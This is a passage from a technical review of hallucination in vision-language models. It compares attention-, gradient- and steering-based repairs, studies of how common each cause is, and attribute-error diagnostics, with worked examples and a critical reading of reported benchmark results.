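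The evidence for the square itself is clearer. When Si and colleagues directly strengthened the top 25% of tokens, wherever they lay, adversarial accuracy fell below that of the unmodified model, to about VCD's level. So how tightly attention clusters seems to be a better guide to whether an object is present than how strong the attention is.

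## The view that image evidence is present but not used

A VLM may also hallucinate because it fails to use correct evidence from the image. The image tokens may show that there is no fork, but little of this information reaches the position where the model picks the next word, because attention there goes to earlier text or to attention sinks. On the language-prior view, the evidence does reach that position, but the prior outweighs it. If the evidence instead fails to arrive, contrastive decoding would correct the output without fixing the cause, and a better repair would change how much the model draws on each part of its input.

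The image evidence is at least sometimes present. For example, the verbalization lens separated present from absent objects almost perfectly in the image tokens of Qwen3 models. It's harder to show that models fail to use this evidence because of attention.

### Raising attention to every image token

The simplest remedy is to raise attention to all the image tokens. Liu, Zheng and Chen proposed this in 2024 in a method called PAI. As Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, PAI multiplies the attention scores of the image tokens by 1.5 before the softmax. A positive score s becomes

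s′ = (1 + α)s, with α = 0.5.

PAI does this in every attention head, then pushes the logits away from those the model gives without the image.

Because the softmax is exponential, the tokens with the highest scores gain the most. A score of 1 grows to 1.5, which multiplies the token's weight by 1.6 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A score of 2 grows to 3, which multiplies the weight by 2.7. If the image tokens with the highest scores are attention sinks, they get most of the extra attention.

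Suppose a VLM has to say whether there is a fork in a photograph without cutlery, and one attention head chooses among four tokens. A patch of bare tablecloth beside the plate is evidence for "no", and each unit of attention to it changes the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit by −8. The word "fork" in the question changes it by +6 per unit. The start-of-text token and a patch of wall are attention sinks with no effect on the answer:

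| Token | Score | Weight | Push toward "yes" | Score with PAI | Weight with PAI | Push with PAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of text | 3.0 | 53% | 0 | 3.0 | 39% | 0 |
| Wall patch | 2.0 | 20% | 0 | 3.0 | 39% | 0 |
| Tablecloth patch | 1.0 | 7% | −0.58 | 1.5 | 9% | −0.69 |
| "fork" in the question | 2.0 | 20% | 1.18 | 2.0 | 14% | 0.85 |
| Total | | | 0.60 | | | 0.16 |

PAI raises the image's share of attention from 27% to 47%, but nearly all of the increase goes to the part of the image showing the wall. The head's push toward "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.16, and about three-quarters of that drop comes from the word "fork" losing weight rather than the tablecloth gaining it. A repair that raises image attention can therefore work mainly by reducing the text's influence.

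PAI's results depend a lot on the task. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that PAI lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 52.8% to 39.1%, and the captions mentioned almost as many real objects as before. But when Chan and colleagues ran PAI on the same model with six sets of yes-or-no questions, accuracy changed by less than one point on each set. On POPE's adversarial questions, it fell from 82.2% to 81.7%.

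PAI also uses the same multiplier whether the model is ignoring the image or already relying on it. Later methods first try to measure how much the model relies on the image.

### Balancing influence with gradients

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, measure how sensitive the next prediction is to each input token. Their method, GACD, defines the influence of token j as

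Iⱼ = ‖∂z/∂tⱼ‖₁,

where z holds the logits and tⱼ is the token's vector. The double bars mean that GACD adds up the absolute values of all the gradients. It then totals the influence of the image tokens, the user's prompt and the words already written. The absolute values discard the direction of each effect, so a patch that raises the logit for "fork" counts the same as one that lowers it.

GACD also tries to handle objects that often appear together. For each noun in the caption so far, it finds the one image token with the most influence on that noun. When the next word is a noun, the model runs a second time with only these image tokens and the text, and GACD computes

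new logits = (1 + a)z − a·z°,

where z° holds the logits from the second run. If the caption has mentioned a plate, the second run has the plate's token but no other part of the image, so it tends to favour things that usually accompany plates. Subtracting it strengthens the rest of the image. For words other than nouns, the second run has no image tokens at all, which makes GACD a form of contrastive decoding whose strength depends on the measured influence.

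GACD sets *a* so that the image's influence matches that of the prompt or the earlier output, whichever is larger. Suppose the image has an influence of 30 and the text 70 in the normal run, and 5 and 80 in the second run. Then *a* = (70 − 30)/(30 − 5 + 80 − 70) = 1.14, and both influences come to about 59 after the subtraction. The calculation is approximate because the sum of absolute gradients for a difference isn't the difference of the two sums.

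The method lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an absent object from 48.8% to 41.0%. Wang and colleagues also added the parts of GACD one at a time. The last part, an early stop, ends the caption when the image's share of the influence gets too low:

| Model | Unmodified | Stronger image | Named objects separated | Early stop added | Caption length, first and last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
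| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% | 46.4% | 46.2% | 41.0% | 99.8 → 85.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.8% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 47.4% | 101.3 → 93.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59.2% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 45.0% | 105.3 → 83.5 |

Half to two-thirds of the improvement comes from the early stop, which shortens the captions. Separating the named objects, the most novel part of the method, adds less than half a point.

Another of their experiments may explain why. They collected 100 images with a chair but no table and 100 with a table but no chair. mPLUG-Owl2 hallucinated the missing object in 47 of the 200 images (23.5%). In 15 of those 47 (31.9%), the same image token was the most influential for both the real and the hallucinated object. GACD's separation targets this overlap, so it doesn't address the other 32 cases.

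Measuring first seems to prevent some harm. On POPE's adversarial questions, GACD raised mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy from 72.5% to 84.2% and LLaVA-1.5's from 80.9% to 83.5%. In InternVL2, the image already had more than half the influence. GACD left that model's accuracy at 85.8%, while VCD lowered it to 83.2%. On AMBER, GACD cut LLaVA-1.5's rate of absent objects from 7.8% to 5.6% without lowering Cover. Its yes-or-no results on AMBER were probably copied by mistake, because all four figures match those of a different, unmodified model in the same table.

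GACD takes about twice as long as ordinary decoding (385 milliseconds per POPE question instead of 191), much like VCD.

### Dependence on recent words

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, reach nearly the opposite diagnosis. They find that hallucinated words depend too little on the text the model has just written. Their measure, LVLMs-Saliency, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and takes the absolute value:

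S = |A × ∂L/∂A|,

where A is the attention weight and L is the loss for the chosen word. They average S over the heads, several layers and the earlier output words. When Qwen2-VL-7B described a room, the correct word "wallpaper" had high saliency toward the recent words, while the hallucinated "blue" had low saliency toward all of them. The plain attention maps of the two words looked alike.

One proposed repair draws a candidate word and accepts it only if its saliency is at least 0.6 times the recent average. Otherwise it draws another, and if every candidate fails, it takes the one with the highest saliency. A second proposed repair, LocoRE, multiplies attention to the most recent tokens by 1.15 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 1.20 in Qwen2-VL-7B. Neither repair strengthens attention to the image.

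Both repairs together cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that named an object not in the image from 48.0% to 35.6%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's share from 25.0% to 19.3%. LocoRE alone cut LLaVA's share to 38.4%. On Intern-VL-13B, however, the two repairs together raised the share of named objects that were not in the image from 12.7% to 14.0%.

LocoRE raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 84.0% to 87.3%, even though the first word the model writes is normally its "yes" or "no" answer, so there are no recent output words to strengthen. LocoRE probably strengthens attention to the user's question instead, which may explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues' definition of recent output words includes every position after the system prompt and the image, and in LLaVA-1.5 the question occupies the first of these positions.

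Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel found that the tokens of the user's request store information about the whole image. Attention to text can therefore bring in visual evidence as well as the language prior, which also suggests how GACD and LocoRE could both help. A method that treats all text as prior may suppress some of the visual evidence it is meant to restore.

LocoRE takes little computation because it needs no gradients, but setting its strength too high can harm accuracy. With the multiplier at 2 and the other repair still on, LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy collapsed to 57.8%. The paper at one point recommends a setting that would make the multiplier 2.2, which must be a misprint. The first repair needs a gradient for each candidate word. Making it stricter by raising its threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object to 30.0%, but increased the time per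 token from 30.8 to 41.2 milliseconds.

### A fixed direction from contribution maps

VaLSe avoids computing gradients while the model answers. Chen and colleagues do the attribution in advance on a set of sample images:

1. They pick the words in each response that depend most on the image and draw VaLSe's contribution map for each.
2. They mask the patches that contribute least and run the model on both the original and the masked image, with the same response.
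3. In each layer, they subtract the hidden features of the original from those of the masked version. The main direction of these differences, which they find with singular value decomposition, becomes the steering vector.

At run time, VaLSe adds the same vector to the features of each layer for every image. This should require very little extra computation per word, but it relies on the same shift helping with every image, rather than measuring what the model is using in the current one.

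With VaLSe, 10.0% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 named were absent from the image, down from 13.4%. On AMBER, this share fell from 7.2% to 5.5%, and Cover improved slightly. For Qwen2-VL, the share of captions that named an absent object fell from 44.4% to 39.6%, but the share of named objects that were absent barely changed, from 8.71% to 8.66%. Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen2-VL's more complex image features make its words harder to trace.

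The contribution maps may not be essential. In a test with captions of at most 64 tokens, 16.7% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an object absent from the image when VaLSe was used, compared with 20.4% for greedy decoding and 17.4% for VTI-vision, another method that shifts the hidden features. The reported uncertainties are 2.4 points for VaLSe and 2.0 for VTI-vision, so the test doesn't show which of the two steering methods works better.

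Some of the improvement also comes from removing words for objects that are in the image. Chen and colleagues used their maps to inspect words that CHAIR had marked as hallucinated. One referred to a real handbag that the annotators had missed. Another was "cell phone", which the model had apparently inferred from an Apple logo on a laptop. VaLSe removed both kinds of word because it steers the model toward the main objects and away from small or unclear ones. CHAIR counts the loss of the real handbag as an improvement.

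### Separating the image and text within one head

The method from Cheng and colleagues, Causal Route Gating (CRG), comes closest to testing whether the text overrides the image inside the model. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it splits exactly into an image part and a text part:

O = Σ(image) aⱼvⱼ + Σ(text) aⱼvⱼ

The effect of each part is the change in a score when the part is removed from that head alone. The score is the log-probability of the current word for captions, and the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for yes-or-no questions. Removing every part separately would take over 2,000 runs per word in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so CRG estimates all the effects from one gradient. It multiplies each part of a head's output by the gradient of the score with respect to that output.

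This corrects a basic weakness of attention shares, which rise whenever attention to text falls and do not reflect what the value vectors contain. When LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "yes" to one question, the image's share of attention was nearly the same for all heads in the middle layers, but the estimated effects differed from head to head.

CRG acts only on heads whose image and text parts have opposite effects on the score. It leaves the image part unchanged and multiplies the text part by a number between 0 and 0.5 if the image lowers the score and the text raises it, or between 0.5 and 1 if the reverse is true. In each of these two groups, CRG changes only the roughly 11 heads where the image has the smallest share of the total effect.

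In the four-token example, the image part contributes −0.58 and the text part 1.18. The image's share of the total magnitude is 0.58/(0.58 + 1.18), or 33%. If CRG selects this head and multiplies the text part by 0.2, the text contributes 0.24 and the head's total falls from 0.60 to −0.34. The head now pushes the answer towards "no", although the wall patch's contribution has not increased.

CRG substantially lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object, from 52.8% to 34.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.2% to 32.4% in Qwen-VL-Chat. The captions became slightly longer and mentioned at least as many real objects, so CRG's improvement, unlike GACD's, didn't come from reducing the content of the captions.

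The results on POPE are weaker than they look. CRG raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's adversarial accuracy from 79.0% to 84.4%, but the 79.0% matches the baseline Leng and colleagues got with sampling, although Cheng and colleagues say they used greedy decoding unless they specify otherwise. With greedy decoding, the unmodified model scored 80.9% in GACD's tests and 83.6% in those of AGLA and VPFC. Against those baselines, the gain would be about 1 to 3.5 points. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. CRG's accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the random questions is 91.5%, which implies an F1 of at least 90.6% when half of the objects are present, but the reported F1 is 89.2%.

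The ablation also raises a question about the explanation that heads in which the text supports a word against the image are the sign of hallucination. When Cheng and colleagues left those heads alone and weakened the text only in heads where it opposed the word, 35.2% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, almost as low as the full method's 34.2%. Perhaps weakening the text in any small set of middle-layer heads has a similar effect. Gating randomly chosen heads would test this.

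CRG takes 2.27 times as long per token as ordinary decoding and needs almost no extra memory. Its developers don't expect it to help when the image and text parts share the same error, or when the model has misread the image.

### Whether attention to the image falls

If models hallucinate because they attend too little to the image, attention to it should be lower when they hallucinate. Yu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026), using 1,000 correct and 1,000 hallucinated samples from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They averaged the image's share of attention over all layers and heads, once at the latest position and once over the latest 32 text positions. Both times, the values for correct and hallucinated samples overlapped heavily, and attention to the image was not significantly lower for hallucinations.

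This is good evidence against the reasoning behind PAI. It doesn't rule out a problem in a few heads, which an average over about a thousand heads would hide. It also doesn't rule out the failure CRG is designed to detect, in which the image gets attention but has little effect on the word.

Yu and colleagues believe that certain attention heads are at fault. Their method, Fox, scores each head by its attention to the system prompt multiplied by how widely it spreads its attention over the image. In layers 2 to 13, Fox disrupts the 40–45% of heads with the highest scores, which seem to have stopped using the image, and adds the resulting logits to the normal ones. It doesn't directly raise attention to the image. Choosing heads by score worked better than choosing them at random, a control that most of these studies lack.

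The size of Fox's effect is less certain. Fox raised LLaVA-1.5's adversarial POPE accuracy from 76.8% to 81.9% with sampling. But when the two sets of logits nearly agree, Fox doubles the second set before adding it to the first, which roughly triples every logit. As with AGLA, this makes sampling less random without adding any evidence. The paper reports that Fox still beats VCD and SID with greedy decoding.

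The image may also get enough attention overall, but on the wrong patches. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Clearly Before Answering*, weighted attention by its gradient on MME questions. The ten highest-scoring tokens held 35.8% of the total score for hallucinated answers and 20.1% for correct ones. In one LLaVA-1.5 head, the ten most attended tokens were all background, and a token showing a man's head received about a tenth as much attention. Removing the two to ten most attended tokens and rescaling the rest raised the MME score, but removing more lowered it, probably because this also removed useful tokens.

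These results seem to conflict with Fox, which treats scattered attention as the warning sign. The two studies could both be right because they use different measures and tasks, but neither concentrated nor scattered attention is a reliable sign of hallucination by itself.

### Attention on the system prompt

The largest attention sinks are often outside the image. According to earlier work cited by Chan and colleagues, the system prompt and the start-of-text token often take more than 70% of the attention in a VLM's language model. Chan and colleagues tested whether this causes a bias toward answering "yes". In the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they set attention to these tokens to zero and redistributed it to the image and the question in proportion to the attention each already had. If the removed share is 70%, every remaining weight becomes about 3.3 times as large (1/(1 − 0.7)).

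On HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions and reasoning questions, the share of "yes" answers fell from 89.8% to 59.6%, much closer to the correct 42.2%. They also tried moving all of the attention to one destination. The table gives accuracy on HallusionBench, on three tests with pairs of nearly identical images or captions, and on MME:

| Test | Unmodified | System to both | System to question | System to image | Question to image |
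| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HallusionBench | 45.6% | 53.3% | 58.0% | 51.5% | 47.2% |
| NaturalBench | 60.2% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 62.5% |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5% | 62.8% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Winoground | 53.4% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 57.2% | 54.9% |
| MME | 79.0% | 72.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 78.2% |

Increasing attention to the question helped more than increasing attention to the image, except on MME. Removing attention from the system prompt without redistributing it changed little, so the prompt itself does not seem to push the model toward "yes". The benefit comes from strengthening the other inputs.

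Moving the start token's attention to other inputs can help only if those inputs together favour the right answer. In the four-token example, moving it to the other three tokens would raise the push toward "yes" from 0.60 to 1.29 and make the error worse. The gains in the real model suggest that the question's tokens carry useful evidence by the last layers, which fits Kaduri and colleagues' findings about them. So this objection doesn't refute the view that VLMs leave evidence unused, but the unused evidence isn't only in the image tokens.

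Performance on MME got worse because the model answered "yes" too rarely. The same happened on POPE, where accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on the adversarial questions but fell from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random ones. Chan and colleagues argue that system attention encourages the model to read the input coarsely, which is enough to recognise a landmark but not to tell two similar captions apart. A general shift toward "no" would also explain much of this pattern, since it helps most where the model says "yes" too often.

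*CausalLens* also targets the system prompt, but mostly in the middle layers. It selects heads whose attention varies most across the image and subtracts the system tokens' contribution. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its F1 on the adversarial questions was 85.2% when it acted on the middle 30% of layers, 84.7% on the first 30% and 84.9% on the last 30%. Such small differences are weak evidence of where the problem lies. The tests covered only short, single-turn tasks, so its effect on long descriptions is unknown.

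The effect Chan and colleagues found is also narrow. On NaturalBench questions answered with "A" or "B" instead of "yes" or "no", moving the system attention raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. It gave no consistent gain on LLaVA-1.5-13B and almost no gain on Qwen2-VL-7B.

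## The view that causes differ from case to case

Some researchers think that errors such as miscounting dwarfs, calling a papaya an apple and overlooking a spoon have different causes. On this view, the language prior, misleading regions and unused evidence each cause some errors, and a repair works only on errors with the matching cause. That could explain why, as *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) points out, a single repair often struggles to do well across several benchmarks. If so, a system should diagnose an error before trying to correct it. The benefit of diagnosis would depend partly on how common each cause is.

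### Estimates of how common each cause is

Che and colleagues attribute most false objects to the image. They call a factor the dominant cause of a false object if changing that factor makes the object disappear or change. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe their 200 selected images again with enough noise to remove most of the visual information. About 80% of the false objects disappeared, and the researchers attributed these to "visual bias", which covers both ambiguous images and a poor match between image features and words. EAZY, which zeroes the image tokens that receive the most attention, failed to remove 43% of the remaining 20%. The researchers attributed this group, 8.6% of the total, to the language prior, and the last 11.4% to other factors, such as unbalanced training data.

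*Same Attention, Different Truths* uses a different test. For 500 random COCO images, the researchers masked the patches that each false word in LLaVA-1.5-7B's description attended to most in layers 20 to 27, then had the model describe the image again. If the false word disappeared, they attributed it to visual uncertainty, as when the model called a round, ceramic-looking area a bowl. If the word persisted, they attributed it to a contextual prior, as when the model reported a microwave in a kitchen that didn't have one. Visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual priors.

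The language prior's share is therefore 8.6% in one study and about a third in the other, but most of the gap comes from the definitions. Che and colleagues counted an object only if it survived both the noise and EAZY, while the masking study required it to survive one change. The results look more alike when each change is considered separately:

| Change to the input | Images | False objects that disappeared | False objects that persisted |
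| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy noise | 200 selected | 80% | 20% |
| Top five attended tokens set to zero | 200 selected | 74% | 26% |
| Most attended patches masked | 500 random | about 67% | about 33% |

Noise is a poor test of whether the image caused an error. As Che and colleagues acknowledge, it shortens the captions, so some objects disappear regardless of what caused them. It can also remove the earlier words that trigger an error through the language prior. If the model wrote "microwave" because it had already written "kitchen", noise that hides the kitchen removes both words, and the test counts the microwave as a visual error. Noise also created far more new false objects than the number that persisted. Che and colleagues take this as evidence of visual bias, whereas Leng and colleagues had interpreted hallucinations on noisy images as a sign of the language prior.

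Masking is more specific, but a false word may disappear only because the model writes a different description the second time. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because the study used CHAIR to identify the false objects, and some of them were probably real objects that the annotators had missed. Real objects usually remain in the description after masking, so these labelling errors would inflate the share attributed to the contextual prior. The percentages are better evidence of how easily false objects disappear than of what caused them.

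### Short answers and long descriptions

The mixture of causes may also depend on the task. *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the language prior matters most in long descriptions, because they contain a lot of text that can influence the output, while short answers fail mainly because of the visual features. In LLaVA-1.5, the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors averaged 0.158 for correct answers and −0.122 for hallucinated ones. The paper also compares gradient maps for 500 correct and 500 hallucinated answers. The maps for hallucinated answers were more scattered than those for correct answers when the object was present, and more concentrated when it was absent.

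To test for a cause, they changed the image encoder or its input and measured accuracy on POPE. Noise, lower resolution and a weaker encoder lowered average accuracy from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%, which almost any account of hallucination would predict. The result with a stronger encoder is more informative, because it raised accuracy to 86.4% and so removed about one in seven errors. The experiment covers only yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't test the claim about long descriptions.

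Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on pairs of nearly identical images, one of which had tiny pixel changes designed to make the model hallucinate. On POPE's adversarial questions, this training reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B but omission in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The reported precision and recall imply that LLaVA's false "yes" answers fell from about 529 to 335 out of 1,500, while Qwen's rose from about 74 to 147. Qwen's accuracy still improved, from 86.4% to 87.7%, because it recognised more of the objects that were present.

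### A logit-lens check with two remedies

*Same Attention, Different Truths* turns its two categories into a repair. It first looks for false words with a logit-lens consistency check:

1. It treats a word as an object if the word's average attention to the image in layers 20 to 27 is above 0.15.
2. It finds the three image tokens that the word attends to most, and reads each with the logit lens.
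3. It compares the resulting words with the object's name. If they are close enough in meaning, it treats the object as real, and otherwise as a hallucination.

For example, the tokens that "suitcase" attended to decoded to "suit" and "lug" (from "luggage"), which match the word. A hallucinated "cell phone" attended to a blurry patch on the ground that didn't decode to a phone. In descriptions of 500 COCO images by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the check had a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%, compared with 67% and 69% for the internal confidence measure from Jiang and colleagues.

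The check can't detect every error that the image causes. In EAZY's fruit stand example, the papaya tokens decoded as "apple" and "orange", so the check would accept both words. The check is better at catching words without visual support than words with misleading support, even though the method's first remedy is meant for errors that come from the image.

Once the check flags a word, the method masks the attended patches and generates the description again. If the word disappears, the method keeps the new description. If the word persists, the method adds visual evidence to the prediction directly:

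new logits = (1 − α)·z_patch + α·z_masked

Here z_patch is the logit-lens reading of the most attended image token, and z_masked is the model's logits for the masked image. Suppose the model keeps reporting a microwave while attending to an oven. If z_masked is 3.0 for "microwave" and 2.5 for "oven", z_patch is 1.0 and 4.0 respectively, and α is 0.5, the new logits are 2.0 and 3.25, so "oven" now scores higher. This remedy assumes that the image token contains the right evidence and that the model isn't using it.

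The full method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 49.8% to 26.8%. On AMBER, it cut the share of named objects that were absent from 6.9% to 2.8% without lowering Cover. But PAI, which raises attention to every image token whatever the cause, cut the first figure to 29.8%. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 24.0% with the two-remedy method and 24.7% with PAI, a difference of three or four captions in 500. Matching the remedy to the cause was therefore barely better than a uniform repair on the newer model.

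### From objects to attributes

Causes may also vary with the type of error. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the components of five VLMs that drive false "yes" answers about objects. They added heavy noise to the image tokens, restored one component at a time to its normal state, and measured how much each restoration favoured the correct answer. Weakening the components most associated with hallucination reduced object hallucinations by up to 76%. The same change reduced errors about relations but not about attributes, which suggests that attribute errors arise differently.

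They also found that the components that supported correct answers pushed toward the false answer when the model hallucinated. This is partly a result of the test itself, because restoring a component tends to bring back the model's normal answer, which is wrong on those questions.

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, studied attributes in detail. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B questions such as "Is the jacket leather?" about the colour, material or state of objects in photographs. The correct answer to 3,597 of the questions was "no", which gives 10,791 cases over the three models. Their system, VISOR, runs each question twice and computes two margins:

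- The visual margin m is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" with the real image.
- The prior margin m₀ is the same difference with a null image, in this case a uniform grey square.

The model answers "yes" when the visual margin, m, is above zero. The researchers argue that attribute errors come from the visual signal rather than the language prior, because m predicts the errors far better than the prior margin, m₀. The rank correlation between m and errors was 0.755 for Qwen, 0.760 for InternVL and 0.835 for LLaVA, compared with 0.177, 0.066 and 0.066 for m₀.

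### What the two margins can show

The first set of correlations is close to meaningless, because the sign of m is the model's answer. On a question whose correct answer is "no", the model makes an error exactly when m is positive, so the test correlates m with whether m is positive. If a share q of the values is positive, the rank correlation must be √(3q(1 − q)), whatever m measures. VISOR's reported error rates give a q of 25.5% for Qwen, 26.0% for InternVL and 36.7% for LLaVA. The formula gives 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, which match the reported correlations to three decimal places.

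The name "visual margin" is also misleading, because m is the complete prediction and includes any influence from the text. According to the paper, m − m₀ is the better estimate of what the image contributes.

A second argument has the same flaw. The researchers found 278 "conflict cases" about colour in which the null image favoured "yes" but the real image gave a negative m. None was a hallucination, and they take this to confirm that the image changes the model's behaviour. But a negative m means that the model answered "no", so the error rate had to be zero. These cases do show that an image can overturn a bias toward "yes". To judge how often the prior prevails, one would also need the number of cases in which the null image favoured "yes" and the model still answered "yes".

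The weak correlations with the prior margin are evidence, because the definitions don't force them to be low. But a model that is shown a grey square may answer "no" because the square contains no jacket, rather than because of what it has learned about what jackets are usually made of. The researchers partly address this by showing that black, white and noisy images give similar margins, and that Qwen and InternVL also have similar margins with no image.

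Comparing individual words gives the best support for the view that causes differ. Colour words with a higher prior margin had more errors (a correlation of 0.42 over 49 words), but material words showed almost no correlation (0.03). The material words with the most persistent errors, such as "rubber" and "leather", had a prior margin of zero or below. Contrastive decoding with a null image can't correct those errors, because subtracting a zero or negative prior margin leaves the "yes" margin unchanged or raises it.

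VISOR's explanation for the material errors is less secure. VISOR measures a signal-to-noise ratio for each word, the size of the average margin divided by the margin's standard deviation. For the difficult words in Qwen, this ratio fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 at layer 36, and the researchers conclude that the late layers lose the visual signal. But a ratio of 35 means the margin was almost the same for every image, which could equally mean that the model hadn't yet begun to distinguish the images. A classifier they trained on the vectors at layer 28 provides better evidence. It lowered the false positive rate for materials by 10.8 percentage points while missing 5.6 points more of the true attributes, so that layer holds some information that the final answer doesn't use.

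### Recalibrating, abstaining or retraining

VISOR chooses its repair by the kind of attribute. For colour and state, it recalibrates, answering "yes" only if m − γm₀ is above zero, with γ set in advance. For material, it either declines to answer or loads an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the image encoder that the researchers trained for that one word.

The recalibration is a form of contrastive decoding. The usual contrastive formula, applied to the margins, gives (1 + a)m − am₀, which has the same sign as m − γm₀ when γ = a/(1 + a). The standard setting of a = 1 corresponds to γ = 0.5. VISOR therefore corrects colour errors by subtracting an estimate of the language prior, although the paper presents its success as evidence against the prior as the main cause.

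The table shows what recalibration does to answers about colour. The share of true colours that the model confirmed follows from the reported rates of "yes" answers:

| Model | False positives | True colours confirmed | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% → 22.2% | 84% → 72% | 73.7% → 71.4% | 73.9% → 75.1% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% → 15.4% | 84% → 67% | 74.7% → 71.7% | 75.2% → 76.9% |
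| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% → 29.8% | 83% → 67% | 67.8% → 65.2% | 65.8% → 68.9% |

For Qwen, recalibration removed about 196 false "yes" answers and 160 correct ones, so most of the effect is a general shift toward "no". Subtracting the same constant from every margin would show whether the prior margin adds anything to that shift.

VCD seems to do worse, but its results are unclear. One table gives its false positive rate for Qwen on colour as 38.0%, and another gives 33.8%, which is also the unmodified model's rate. The reported accuracy fits only 38.0%.

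VISOR declines to answer about words with a low signal-to-noise ratio, which works better than declining at random. For Qwen on materials, declining 14.2% of the questions lowered the false positive rate from 15.7% to 10.2%, whereas declining the same share at random would leave it at 13.5% or higher. A stricter threshold lowered the rate to 4.8%, but VISOR then declined 45.5% of the questions.

The researchers trained adapters for six materials with high error rates. The average false positive rate for these materials fell from 38.1% to 23.9% in Qwen, from 44.7% to 32.8% in InternVL and from 34.2% to 26.8% in LLaVA. The labels matter when interpreting the result for "steel". When the researchers inspected Qwen's 20 false positives for this word, they found that 18 of the objects did look metallic, and they put the true error rate at 4.5% instead of 45.5%. The adapter halved the original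 rate to 22.7%, or about 10 cases, so at least eight of the answers it changed were ones the researchers had not counted as true errors.

The link between attribute and cause doesn't hold for every model either. In LLaVA, recalibration should have reduced errors about state but had no effect on them. It lowered the false positive rate for materials from 25.8% to 18.6%, even though it should have failed there, but the model also missed 7.1 percentage points more of the true materials.

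### Failing to recognise and failing to know

Some questions require knowledge that isn't in the image, so a model can fail in more ways. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) describe a VLM that was shown a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang and asked where it was. It mistook the building for the Forbidden City and answered Beijing. Another model recognised a pale tussock moth but said it was native to North America instead of Europe and Asia, an error that a better view of the moth wouldn't have corrected.

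They sort such cases with four checks, which form a tree:

1. Recognition: the model must say "yes" when asked whether the image shows the right entity, and "no" to three similar alternatives. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity".
2. Visual evidence: the researchers gradually blur and degrade images that the model recognises. The first version that it no longer recognises gets the label "visual-evidence failure".
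3. Answer: if the model recognises the entity, they check its answer to the original question.
4. Factual access: if the answer is wrong, they name the entity, asking "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?". If the model now succeeds, the label is "unrecallable fact", and otherwise "unknown fact".

They applied the checks to four open VLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 2,116 questions about plants and animals and 4,863 about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. They had removed every question that any of the models could answer with a white canvas in place of the image. Unknown facts accounted for 51–64% of the plant and animal questions, unknown entities for 6–26%, and unrecallable facts for 13–21%. For the other questions, the shares were about 37%, 9–23% and 14–21%, respectively.

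These labels also depend on the tests. Because the recognition check supplies the name, a model may confirm "Mukden Palace" without being able to produce the name on its own. Its later error would be labelled a failure to recall a fact, even though the difficulty was in recognising the building.

Vo and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, on the model's hidden states for each check, to predict the label before the model answers. They scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect. The best probes averaged 86.7 for recognition (random guessing scored 74.5), 97.0 for visual evidence (31.4), 62.7 for a correct answer (29.6) and 53.5 for factual access (49.8). The visual evidence score is so high partly because the probe has to recognise damage that the researchers added. The factual access score is barely better than chance, so the probes can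 hardly tell a fact the model lacks from one it can't retrieve. However, the random figure for factual access may be too high, since one of the weaker probes scored only 33.2.

The predicted label then determines what help the VLM gets from GPT-5, a much stronger system. GPT-5 repairs a degraded image, identifies an unknown entity, or supplies one to three facts when the VLM appears to lack them. For a fact the VLM cannot recall, the VLM names the entity and GPT-5 only rewrites the question to include that name. When the VLM answered again, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, for example from 6.3% to 45.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B on plants and animals, and from 31.5% to 62.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the other questions.

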